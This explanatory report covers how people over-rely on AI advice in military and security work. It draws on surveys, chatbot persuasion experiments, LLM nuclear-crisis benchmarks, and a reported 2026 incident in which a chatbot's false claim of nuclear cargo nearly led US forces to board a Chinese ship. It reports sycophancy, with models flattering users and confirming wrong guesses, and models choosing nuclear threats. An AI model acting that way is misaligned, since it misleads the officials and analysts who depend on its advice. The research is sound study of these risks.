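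Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of calibrated trust. The cadets reacted sensibly to the only information they had about the adviser, but that information was useless, because the adviser described as well tested was wrong as often as the other one. Officers who rely on such assurances in the field need the testing to have been done honestly and under realistic conditions.

The cadets also had more mixed opinions about AI than the public. They were more excited by it and saw more benefits, but were more likely to call it dangerous. The share of the public who agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than people was 27 percentage points larger than the share who disagreed. Among cadets, the share who disagreed was larger by seven points.

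### Whether training explains the difference

West Point teaches all its cadets the basics of AI, and its theme for the 2024–25 academic year was "The Human and the Machine". Kahn and colleagues suggest that this education, together with military training in making decisions, made the cadets harder to mislead, but they admit that they cannot prove it. Defense One reported the result less cautiously in *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), although the study did not train anyone. The study compared people who had chosen West Point and been admitted with people who had not.

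The most obvious alternative explanation is skill. The comparison group got 52% of the practice answers right, with unlimited time and immediate feedback, when guessing would give 50%. Many of them evidently could not do the task, or did not try. People who are guessing lose nothing by taking advice, but those who can see the shape of the wing tip have a reason to overrule it. The gap between the groups remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude test of skill, since a person who guesses has an even chance of getting at least three right. The adjustment therefore removes only part of the difference in ability.

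Differences in effort between the cadets and the public could produce the same pattern. The cadets took the survey at their course director's invitation, while the public answered questions for a polling firm.

The gap between the 2022 and 2025 samples is another problem, because chatbots became widely available in those years and many people saw AI make confident mistakes for the first time. Kahn and colleagues reply that aircraft look the same as they did in 2022 and that the average person has learned little about AI since. But they also attribute part of the cadets' higher AI background to the spread of AI tools over those three years. A new sample of civilians in 2025 would have shown whether the timing mattered.

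The groups also differed in nationality. The cadets attended an American academy and the 702 civilians came from nine countries, but the regression does not adjust for country. It does adjust for sex, which matters because 72% of the cadets were men, compared with 43% of the public, and women changed their answers slightly more often in the original survey.

The regression did not find that cadets and civilians with more AI background made fewer errors, which one would expect if AI education had made the difference. The earlier curve does not support that explanation either. Kahn and colleagues place the cadets nearer its well-informed end than the civilians, because the cadets' average AI background was 0.41 compared with 0.25 for the civilians. But the equation from the original survey puts the peak of reliance at about 0.42, which suggests that the average cadet had roughly the level of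 AI background at which people are most likely to trust AI too readily. The comparison is loose because the two studies weighted the parts of the score somewhat differently.

None of this shows that the training failed. Military habits of checking before acting may well have helped, and a score for AI knowledge would not measure them. Testing this would require randomly assigning similar people to training or no training. Even comparing new cadets with graduating cadets would be more informative than comparing cadets with civilians, because West Point selected both groups of cadets. Horowitz told Defense One that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now", so even a proven benefit might not extend to the sergeants and reservists who will use many of these systems.

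The experiment also measured only errors of commission, not errors of omission. Participants had no chance to reconsider in the rounds without advice, so the researchers could not observe whether the lack of advice made anyone less careful.

### Israeli personnel and decisions to strike

Labelling a drawing of an aircraft has no consequences, but *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes an experiment by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross in which participants decided whether to approve strikes. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The gap disappeared when they received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias.

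The resulting paper, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), used a close replica of a real targeting system. The sample was 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract, which the security technologist Bruce Schneier reprints in *AI for Military Support* (2026). That is more than eight times the size of the West Point cadet sample, and Israel's forces have used such systems in war.

Unlike the cadets, the Israeli participants cared whether their adviser was a machine. Higher stakes may explain this, since people are often less willing to rely on an algorithm when a mistake would be terrible. But preferring a human source is not necessarily algorithm aversion, because the preference was sound if the human officers really were more reliable. Soldiers who approve fewer strikes in a study may also behave differently after a hundred recommendations on a night shift. Shereshevsky describes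 the research as a single study with clear limitations, and mainly argues that scholars should stop assuming that soldiers will automatically approve whatever a machine proposes.

Experiments can get closer to real behaviour than surveys. An Australian Army Research Centre project put participants into realistic simulations involving lethal force and observed what they did. Its findings suggest that people who work with an AI decision-support system may not always consider its data. If so, some apparent algorithm aversion could be the result of people being too busy to look at the data.

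### What senior officers say they trust

Future generals and admirals will decide which systems the armed forces buy and how units use them. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The survey used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of an imaginary product at once to estimate how much each one matters. According to Lushenko's earlier article on the survey, *Trust but verify* (Modern War Institute), nearly 100 officers gave usable responses, which produced more than 800 ratings. The officers were a convenience sample and do not represent the American armed forces as a whole.

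Each officer read nine scenarios about a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology against an equally strong enemy. The scenarios varied nine features:

- whether the technology operated on the ground, in the air or in space
- its purpose, from relaying communications to carrying out strikes
- its precision
- its degree of autonomy
- the number of civilians killed
- the number of American soldiers saved
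- its contribution to the mission
- whether there was no regulation, American regulation or international regulation
- which other country had adopted it

The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 to 1, so one step on the original scale equals 0.25. Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect. Going from the fewest deaths to the most lowered trust by 0.31, a little more than one step. The highest precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with the lowest, and full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared with a system that shared control with a person. International regulation raised trust by 0.09 compared with none. Lushenko emphasises that the regulation was international, but average trust was almost the same under American regulation (0.66 compared with 0.67), so the officers may just have wanted some outside check. Whether the system flew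 or drove made no difference, and neither did its adoption by China or Russia.

Lushenko takes this as evidence against the view that soldiers defer uncritically to machines, but it is only evidence of what they say. The officers received no advice that they could wrongly follow or reject, so their ratings cannot show whether they trusted too much. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warns that such approval does not always require trust. If officers will approve a system they distrust, their stated trust is a poor guide to what they will do.

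The picture of cadets from a follow-up was less encouraging. In November 2023, Lushenko gave a version of the survey to nearly 500 members of the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares students at American universities to become officers. According to the Modern War Institute article, they trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept a less accurate system, particularly if it contributed a lot to the mission. They were young people training to be officers, like the West Point cadets, but they may have had less education about AI, or they may have been bolder in a hypothetical war than they would have been with an aircraft in front of them. The questions in the two surveys differ too much to show which explanation is right.

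### Ministers and chief information security officers

Horowitz and Kahn defend using the general public by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, "rather than elites working in the White House". That is reasonable for their task, but their results were not meant to describe ministers. A minister who reads an AI-written estimate of a neighbour's intentions has nothing like a wing tip to look at. She also gets more than a one-line verdict, because a chatbot can give reasons and answer objections, which may make wrong advice more persuasive. Officials will usually have discussed the estimate before it reaches her.

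The technologies in Lushenko's scenarios relay messages, collect intelligence, protect troops or carry out strikes. None of them advises anyone on whether to go to war, but he presents his findings as evidence about strategic decisions. He argues that officers apply similar standards at every level, and suggests that doubters rewrite the scenarios around deterrence or ending a war. Until someone does this and includes politicians in the study, applying his findings to strategic decisions is a guess.

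No one took part in these studies as a CISO or SOC analyst, and none of the tasks involved a computer network. Advice in the aircraft experiment was wrong about half the time over ten rounds, which is almost the reverse of what security teams face. A triage assistant may be wrong once in a hundred alerts, over thousands of alerts, and people stop checking under those conditions. A security team's most serious mistake may also be one of omission, which the experiment did not measure.

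A CISO also influences how others use the advice by deciding how many alerts each analyst must clear and which ones the software may close by itself. Kahn and colleagues note that if an organisation's procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from leaders' decisions, not from the bias of the person using it. A survey that tests people individually cannot detect this effect of an organisation's procedures.

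## Experiments on how chatbots influence the people they advise

Chatbots, which run on large language models, write fluent paragraphs and adapt their answers to what the user has told them, unlike the one-line adviser in the aircraft experiments. Researchers have begun to measure how this affects readers. Most of their experiments use puzzles and recruit volunteers from university laboratories or online panels, so they are better evidence of how chatbots influence people in general than of how much a chatbot would sway a defence minister or a CISO.

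### Direct answers and cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) of the Wharton School tested what people do when a chatbot offers an answer to a question they could work out themselves. They call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it replaces their own reasoning. Someone who uses a calculator but keeps thinking about the problem has not surrendered in this sense.

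Participants answered seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o as often as they liked. The researchers used hidden instructions to make it give the correct answer to some questions and the obvious wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. Because they dictated the answers, the results depend little on how capable GPT-4o was.

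The first experiment tested 359 people in a university laboratory, who were not recruited for security expertise. Those without a chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with one got 71.0% right when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. Participants with a chatbot opened the chat for slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the correct answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones.

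The last figure overstates how persuasive the chatbot was. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give unaided, so many who followed them would have made the same mistake alone. If people who left the chat closed did as well as they would have without a chatbot, wrong advice reduced the number of correct answers among those who opened it by about 27 per hundred questions. On that assumption, the chatbot misled people in about a third of the cases where they followed its wrong advice. That is still a large effect, but we can't tell from the records how many of these people had stopped thinking, because the records look the same whether someone studied the explanation and found it convincing or just copied the answer.

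Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. Their average rating was 77%, compared with 65% for people without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. In a later experiment, participants rated their confidence in each answer separately and were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. When a manager asks an analyst how sure she is, her reply may therefore reflect the chatbot's confident tone.

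The second experiment gave about half of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per question. Without AI, the time limit cut correct answers from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under the limit, people who used the chatbot regularly got 71.3% right when its advice was correct, but only 12.1% when it was wrong. The limit did not make people follow wrong advice more often (72.3%, compared with 74.6% without a limit), but it made them less able to replace it with the right answer. Across all the experiments, people rejected a wrong answer and found the right one in about 20% of cases, but in only 6% under time pressure.

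In the third experiment, about half of the 450 people recruited online earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and also followed correct advice slightly more often. They had therefore become better at telling good advice from bad, rather than just more suspicious. Shaw and Nave combined the payments with the feedback, so their results cannot show which helped. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, payments alone made no consistent difference, which suggests that the feedback mattered more. A SOC can give analysts such feedback by planting test alerts, but a minister may not learn for years whether an estimate was right.

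### Fluent and confident prose

Shaw and Nave think that fluent, confident answers make people less likely to question them. Their experiments cannot confirm this because the chatbot presented every wrong answer confidently, so there were no hesitant ones for comparison. They found that people who trusted AI more followed its wrong answers more often, while people who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed them less often.

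*The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of chatbot warmth in information searches, also found that participants with more trust in chatbots did better when the chatbot's first answer was right and worse when it was wrong. This doesn't show whether a warm or fluent style creates trust. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites research on knowledge work that addresses fluency more directly. In that research, fluent AI assistance left people feeling that they understood the subject well when they had learned the least. An official who reads a polished summary before a meeting could easily overestimate their understanding in the same way.

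### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to give answers that match the user's beliefs, often at the expense of the truth. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites a 2025 study of seven model families by Wang and colleagues. When a user stated a wrong opinion, the models agreed with it 64% of the time on average.

Batista and Griffiths of Princeton show that a sycophantic chatbot can mislead people without telling them anything false. Suppose an analyst thinks an attack is 60% likely, or odds of three to two. She mentions her suspicion to a chatbot, which searches an archive and finds a genuine report that would be twice as likely if an attack were coming. If she treats the report as a fair sample of the archive, her odds double to three to one. Two more such reports raise them to twelve to one, or 92%. A colleague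 who began 60% sure that the other side's troops were only on exercise could use the same chatbot and archive and end up 92% sure of that.

The general argument assumes a person who revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. After seeing some data, *d*₀, she settles on a hypothesis, *h*\*, with probability *p*(*h*\*|*d*₀). An unbiased adviser would draw the next piece of evidence, *d*₁, from the real world, and after many draws she would approach the truth. A sycophantic adviser draws it from *p*(*d*₁|*h*\*), the evidence one would expect if her hypothesis were true. Averaged over all the hypotheses she might have settled on, this evidence has the same distribution that her existing beliefs predicted, so the average of *p*(*h*|*d*₀, *d*₁) remains *p*(*h*|*d*₀). A group of such people therefore learns nothing, even though each member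 becomes more confident in her first guess.

Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 online participants, again members of the public, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Chat. Participants had to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6, which was that all three were even. In each of three rounds, they stated a guess and their confidence in it, and the chatbot then gave them another example. Someone who guessed "increases by two" would feel confirmed by 8, 10, 12 but would learn from 2, 8, 14 that the guess was too narrow.

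| How the chatbot chose its examples | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Default behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Instructed to fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Instructed to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Took them from a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

Without special instructions, the chatbot did about as much harm as when it was told to confirm people's guesses. The group in the bottom row was right to lose confidence, since most of its members still had not found the rule. The exact size of that loss is uncertain because 16% of the group gave no final rating. In a fifth version, which praised participants but could choose any examples, 11.8% found the rule. Flattery therefore did no more harm than the default behaviour, and the choice of examples seems to have mattered more.

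The puzzle was unusually well suited to producing the effect because any guess that was too narrow had an endless supply of true examples to support it. An archive may contain few genuine reports that support a mistaken theory about a neighbour's army. Participants also had little at stake and typically finished in under six minutes. But users may not notice the problem or object to it. Batista and Griffiths cite experiments by Rathje and colleagues in which people rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use the chatbot again. A ministry that chooses its chatbot by asking staff which one they like could end up with the one that agrees with them most.

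### Reliance that builds up before an error

The Wharton and Princeton experiments lasted a few minutes, but staff who use a chatbot every day may change their habits gradually. Spatola (2024), in *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration*, compared chatbots that gave instructions for solving a task, the answer alone, or both. In a later article on this research, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026), he writes that formats designed for immediate efficiency, especially direct answers, were associated with greater reliance over time. When the chatbot later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at detecting even obvious errors.

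The article does not identify the model or the participants, or give the size of the effect, so it supports the direction of the finding but not an estimate of its size among security staff. If the finding holds for them, a short pilot project would be misleading, because it would record the time saved in the first weeks and end before vigilance had declined. Spatola recommends testing whether users can still detect failures after repeated exposure.

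In a small but longer study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 67 participants judged over four weeks whether pairs of news headlines and images were real. Mansoor reports in *Over-reliance on chatbots can diminish critical-thinking skills, study finds* that assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT were useful for detecting fake news, but that relying on them too much could weaken people's own ability to detect it. This resembles the drop in doctors' unaided detection of tumours after AI support arrived.

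Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, report from their own studies of safety-critical work that bad AI predictions tend to make human experts perform worse. Expertise may therefore not be enough to prevent the harm, despite the earlier finding that automation bias was weaker among experts doing realistic tasks.

### How language models play crisis games

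Most studies of language models in international crises test what a model does when it makes the choices itself. In an early example, *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran a war game with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The teams played advisers to the American president during a crisis with China in the Taiwan Strait. They first set rules for using a new AI weapon, then had to respond after it misfired and caused casualties among Chinese militia crews.

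The researchers separately had three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, simulate whole teams playing the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on ten and GPT-4o on nine. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon target automatically, while GPT-3.5 was the most likely of the three to fire at Chinese vessels. Newer models have replaced all three, so these tendencies are mainly of historical interest.

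The simulated discussions may be more relevant to advice. Lamparth and colleagues found that the simulated advisers kept up a "farcical harmony", and that describing them as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their decisions. An official who used such a model to rehearse a cabinet debate would hear little dissent.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the think tank CSIS and the AI company Scale AI tested eight more recent American and Chinese models on 151 scenarios. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. No human decision-makers took part. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could avoid escalating, or they could threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. The share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese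 models. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear choices were threats. Gemini avoided escalation most often (58%) but also used nuclear weapons most often (1.9%).

The choices depended on details of the question. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. For three models, nuclear choices became more common when the researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and raising a nuclear strike as a possible response. The answers also varied even when only the order of the options changed. The researchers put every question to each model five times, shuffling the options, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. An official who asks once has no sign that the model might have given a different recommendation.

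*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) has frontier models play the leaders of opposing states in a nuclear crisis. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, the norm against using nuclear weapons did not restrain the models. Threats were more likely to provoke escalation than to make the other side yield. Under pressure, the models reduced their violence but never made concessions or withdrew.

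None of these games measured whether a model changes the mind of a person it advises. The experts in the Taiwan Strait game never saw the models' choices, and the other two studies tested only models. A model that often recommends nuclear threats will do little harm if officials dismiss its advice, while even cautious play could be dangerous if the model gives an aggressive minister evidence for what she already believes. Jensen and colleagues included a local official's opinion in every question about arms control or acquiring nuclear weapons, so they had no baseline for measuring whether the models sided with the official.

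The strike experiment with Israeli military personnel measured how people were influenced by a targeting system rather than by a chatbot that could argue with them. To test a chatbot's influence directly, researchers would put officials through a crisis game, record their first choices and then randomly vary whether the chatbot recommended restraint or escalation.

### Changes to how the advice appears

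Designers can supplement training by changing when and how people see an AI's advice. One method is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This is a "cognitive forcing function", a step that makes people think before they can accept advice. Liu and Gao cite experimental evidence that it reduces over-reliance, but do not say by how much. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tests other forcing functions in AI-assisted writing, including one that focuses on the assumptions behind an AI's plan.

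Participants in the Princeton experiment told the chatbot their guess before each new example, and the chatbot then chose examples that fit the guess. This suggests that an analyst who commits to a judgement first should record it where the chatbot cannot read it, and ask for the evidence on troop movements without saying what she suspects. Asking the chatbot to argue against her would probably be less effective, since random examples helped twice as many participants as contradictory ones did.

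There is less support for showing uncertainty. In the used-car experiment, seeing the AI's two assessments conflict did not make participants more cautious. A chatbot could show how much its answers vary by displaying five attempts, as in the nuclear benchmark, although a model can repeat the same mistake five times. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) distinguishes cues about how accurate an AI is at a kind of task from cues attached to a single answer, such as highlighting. Cues about a kind of task are most useful if the AI fails at predictable tasks. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* argues that organisations benefit from systems that are reliably strong at some tasks and reliably weak at others, because people then know which tasks to check.

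Liu and Gao cite research in which explanations made over-reliance on AI worse, and other work in which explanations reduced it because checking the AI's answer was easier than solving the problem alone. Spatola, drawing on a Stanford analysis, adds that users also need a good reason to check. An explanation that is hard to verify may still make the advice look competent. Every wrong answer in the Wharton experiments came with an explanation, but no version of the experiments omitted explanations for comparison, so the size of their effect is unknown.

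Linking a chatbot's claims to their sources makes some errors much easier to spot than others. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes a way to connect claims to the calculations behind them and highlight inconsistencies. To test it, the researchers planted errors in four of ten statements about a dataset. In one of the four, the code had correctly calculated a ratio of 1,844, but the chatbot reported that it was over 2,000. Anyone who follows the link can see that mistake immediately. In another, the chatbot described people of all ages when the question was about those aged 45 to 70, because its code had left out a filter. A reader can catch that error only by noticing the missing step. Links to diplomatic cables have the same weakness, because they let a minister confirm that a cable contains a quotation but don't show her a cable that the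 chatbot left out.

An AI adviser can itself rely too heavily on another tool. Liu and Gao tested this in cybersecurity with eleven configurations of language models and no human participants. The models examined software for security flaws with the help of notes from an automated code analyser, some of which the researchers had falsified. When a note falsely stated that the code contained a safety check, the share of real flaws the models detected fell by up to 19 percentage points. Notes that falsely reported a missing check never significantly reduced the models' accuracy, and often raised it, because the models looked for the check and found it.

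Rewording the instructions did not reliably solve the problem. Having the model check each note against the code in a separate step, then showing it which notes were wrong, worked better. This raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when the notes contained false assurances. A second model improved by about half as much, and that gain was not statistically significant. If a CISO's staff reviewed only the alarms that such a system raises, its false assurances would go unchecked.

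## The false intelligence report on a Chinese ship in 2026

The chatbot experiments measured how an answer affects the person who asked the question. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a chatbot's mistake reached American officers who had never seen the conversation. They read in an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and they prepared to board it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Other outlets mostly retold their story, so the account depends on what a few unnamed people told two reporters.

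### From the ship's manifest to the boarding party

An analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, which lists its cargo. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, this intelligence came from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. The chatbot combined open-source intelligence, which anyone can obtain, with secret signals intelligence, which agencies gather by intercepting communications. It answered that the ship was carrying nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to turn this answer into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

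The report circulated across the US military, and commanders made plans to intercept the ship. Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that a chatbot had helped produce it and had misidentified the cargo. They halted the operation, and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

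Some of CNN's sources vouched for only part of this account. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reprints the passage that attributes the main claims, and other outlets report the rest.

| Part of the account | Basis |
|---|---|
| The military planned to intercept the ship | Four anonymous sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of those sources |
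| Military aircraft were in the air | Two sources, one of whom also described the boarding party |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |
| Chatbots had made similar errors elsewhere in the intelligence agencies | One source |
| What the ship was carrying | Unknown |
| Which chatbot the analyst used | Unknown |
| Why officials looked again, and how they found the error | Unknown |

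Some retellings blurred these differences. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* attributes the boarding party and the aircraft to all four sources. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* describes a near attack on the ship, although CNN had reported a plan to board it. Someone who read the story in ten outlets might think ten newsrooms had confirmed it. Intelligence analysts call this circular reporting and learn to watch for it because one weak source can look like several.

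The accounts also disagree about how the secret material got into the chatbot. In most of them, the chatbot drew on intercepts that the government already held. In The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst supplied the intercepts. The government presumably ran or had approved any chatbot with access to classified databases. If the analyst instead pasted intercepts into a public chatbot, the analyst breached secrecy, in addition to the report being false. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* mentions GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform, only as a possibility. Whether the tool was internal or public may have made little difference to its accuracy, since a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

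Outsiders don't know what the cargo was, so they cannot tell whether the chatbot invented the nuclear connection or read too much into an ambiguous entry in the manifest. Vacuum pumps, for example, are used in both food packaging and uranium enrichment. Anyone who compared the report with the manifest could catch an invented connection, but it might take a specialist in nuclear equipment to catch a misinterpreted entry.

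The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). None of the follow-up articles contains an official confirmation or denial.

### Why officers believed the report

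The officers who received the report have not publicly explained why they believed it, so the reasons given here are partly inferred. The best-supported reason is the format. Ynetnews describes the standard report as a document that military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. That habit made sense when an analyst had to read the sources and write up a judgement to produce one. Now that software can put any claim into the same format within seconds, the format no longer shows that anyone did this work.

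The format also kept readers from telling whether the nuclear claim came from an intercept, a website or the chatbot itself. Mixing sources may have made this worse, because a mention of secret intercepts sounds authoritative and few readers could see the intercepts. Fluent answers can persuade a chatbot's user, but here the second use of AI also removed the signs that a chatbot had been involved.

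Each reader probably also assumed that somebody earlier had checked the claim. No source told CNN this, but it would explain why the report got so far. If four people handle a report and each has a 50% chance of catching an error when checking it, the error gets past all four one time in 16 if they check independently, but every time if each leaves the checking to the others. The officer at the end of the chain sees four approvals in both cases. Even diligent checks would not be independent if all four looked only at the finished text, because they would all lack the same information.

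The war made the claim more believable. American leaders had gone to war vowing to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons, so their officers were looking for things like a ship carrying nuclear components in the region. Missing a real shipment would have been far worse than preparing for an imaginary one, so it was reasonable to start preparing on weak evidence, provided that someone checked the evidence at the same time. But it seems that no one examined it closely until aircraft were already in the air.

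Some intelligence officials blamed the demand for quicker work. Several of CNN's sources also thought that younger staff were readier than their older colleagues to accept a chatbot's answer with too little checking, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. This fits Lushenko's surveys, in which trainee officers trusted military AI more than senior officers did. But the complaint came partly from long-serving officials about their juniors, and the commanders who planned the boarding believed the report too.

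One could also argue that human oversight worked, since people found the error before anyone boarded the ship. That argument is stronger if a required check before every boarding caught the error, which would mean the procedure was slow but sound. If the error was found only because one officer happened to be curious, the next false report might get through. CNN's sources are also unlikely to know about false reports that nobody has caught.

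### What Directive 203 asks of analysts

American intelligence agencies had rules against hiding the basis of a judgement long before chatbots. The main ones are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Director of National Intelligence, the official who oversees the agencies, issued in its 2015 version. It lists nine standards for analytic work. Four of them bear directly on the ship report:

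- describing the quality and credibility of the sources, data and methods
- expressing uncertainty and explaining the reasons for it
- separating the underlying information from the analyst's assumptions and judgements
- considering alternative explanations

The directive also gives analysts a common seven-step vocabulary for probability, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%), in which "likely" means 55–80%. Analysts have to keep probability separate from confidence, which depends on how good the evidence is. Someone who has tested a coin thoroughly can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. An analyst might judge it likely that a crate contains parts for enriching uranium, but have low confidence because the judgement rests on one ambiguous line in a manifest.

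A report on the ship that followed these standards would have stated what the manifest listed, what the intercepts contained and who had inferred a nuclear purpose from them. The 2015 text does not mention chatbots, but using one to draw the central inference is clearly part of the method. Readers who knew that a chatbot had drawn the inference could have asked at the start what officials asked just before the boarding.

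It is still uncertain whether the analyst broke the directive. The directive covers analysis, but "standard intelligence report" could also mean a raw report, which passes on a source's information without assessing it. If this was a raw report, its readers had even more reason to think the nuclear claim came from a source. The published accounts also do not quote what the report contained about its sources or its level of confidence.

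Even a report that appeared to meet every standard might not have been safe to rely on. A language model asked for a report in the approved format can add a paragraph on source quality and the words "moderate confidence", whether or not anyone has assessed the sources. A supervisor who checks only for these elements would approve the report, because she would have to open the manifest to find the error.

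### The 2024 framework and the 2026 strategy

The Biden administration wrote rules specifically for AI in October 2024, in the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*. One rule, which addresses a situation close to the ship case, prohibits agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without a warning that makes this clear to the reader.

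The word "solely" leaves a large gap. The analyst chose the question, started from genuine intelligence and decided to send the result. If any of that counts as a human contribution, the report may not have needed a warning, even though its central claim came from a chatbot. A rule that applied whenever AI supplied a key judgement would have required one.

The framework sets stricter requirements for "high-impact" uses, in which AI output is a principal basis for a decision that could create serious risks, including to national security. Boarding a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's answer would seem to be such a use. Before a high-impact use, agencies have to assess the risks and test the system under realistic conditions. They also have to train its operators, provide human oversight and make clear who is accountable for the decisions.

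But these requirements work best for software with a fixed purpose. An agency can list a program that recognises ships in satellite images, test it on known images and train the people who run it. An analyst might use a chatbot both to shorten an email and to identify nuclear components, and nobody would have registered the second use in advance if the analyst thought of it that day.

The framework also calls for training both the people who build or operate AI systems and those who receive the output. Under it, agencies should define who is responsible at each stage and give staff a way to report misuse. Training the recipients would have helped in this case only if they had known they were reading AI output or had learned to ask whether they were.

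It is unclear how far the framework still applies. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that had led to it and told officials to review the policies made under that order. The revocation did not by itself repeal the framework.

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an "Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy" and promised to "unleash experimentation, eliminate bureaucratic barriers". According to Hindustan Times, a memo on the strategy orders the Pentagon to give all three million of its military and civilian staff direct access to leading American models, including for classified work. The strategy also aims to make new models available within 30 days of public release, which leaves little time to test them on intelligence work.

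Wide access has benefits, but it means that even a small error rate produces many errors. Suppose that one in a hundred of those three million people asks a chatbot one consequential question a week, and that 99% of the answers are right. The department would get 300 wrong answers every week. Whether any of them leads to an operation would depend on how people handle the answers before they reach the commander.

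### Whether a common standard for checking exists

CNN's sources said that no single standard exists for verifying information from AI tools. Other outlets repeated this claim with different scopes. Hindustan Times and Outlook India applied it to how the government verifies what the tools produce. The Indian Express reported more broadly that there is no single set of guidelines for using the technology, while The Maritime Executive reported only a lack of joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in choosing targets.

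The broad claim is wrong, or at least was wrong when the 2024 framework came out, because the framework set common rules for using AI across national security agencies. Directive 203 also applies to the agencies' analysis whatever tools they use. The narrower claim about verification is more plausible. The directive requires analysts to describe their sources and methods, but it doesn't specify whether they must check every chatbot claim against the original document, who should repeat the check, or how to record it. The framework requires testing and oversight for high-impact systems but leaves much of the detail to each agency. This fits the officials' description of different parts of the government using different tools under different safety standards.

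A short common procedure could require the analyst to attach the supporting passage to every claim that might justify an operation, and a second person to read that passage without seeing the chatbot's answer. Unlike a general instruction to be careful, this would leave a record of whether anyone had checked. It would also take some of the time that the Pentagon hopes to save.

Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* also quotes an unnamed source who complained that, as AI spreads in targeting, there is "no real guidance" on how human approval of strikes would protect civilians and friendly troops. The remark is about approving strikes, not writing intelligence reports, and one person's judgement is weak evidence that no guidance exists.

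### Who answered for the report

The published accounts do not mention any discipline, inquiry or change of procedure. They also disagree on who made the mistake. CNN's text attributes the misidentification to the chatbot, while the summary above The Straits Times' article attributes it to the analyst. The Maritime Executive notes that companies using AI stress that the person who delivers the work remains accountable for it, whatever software helped.

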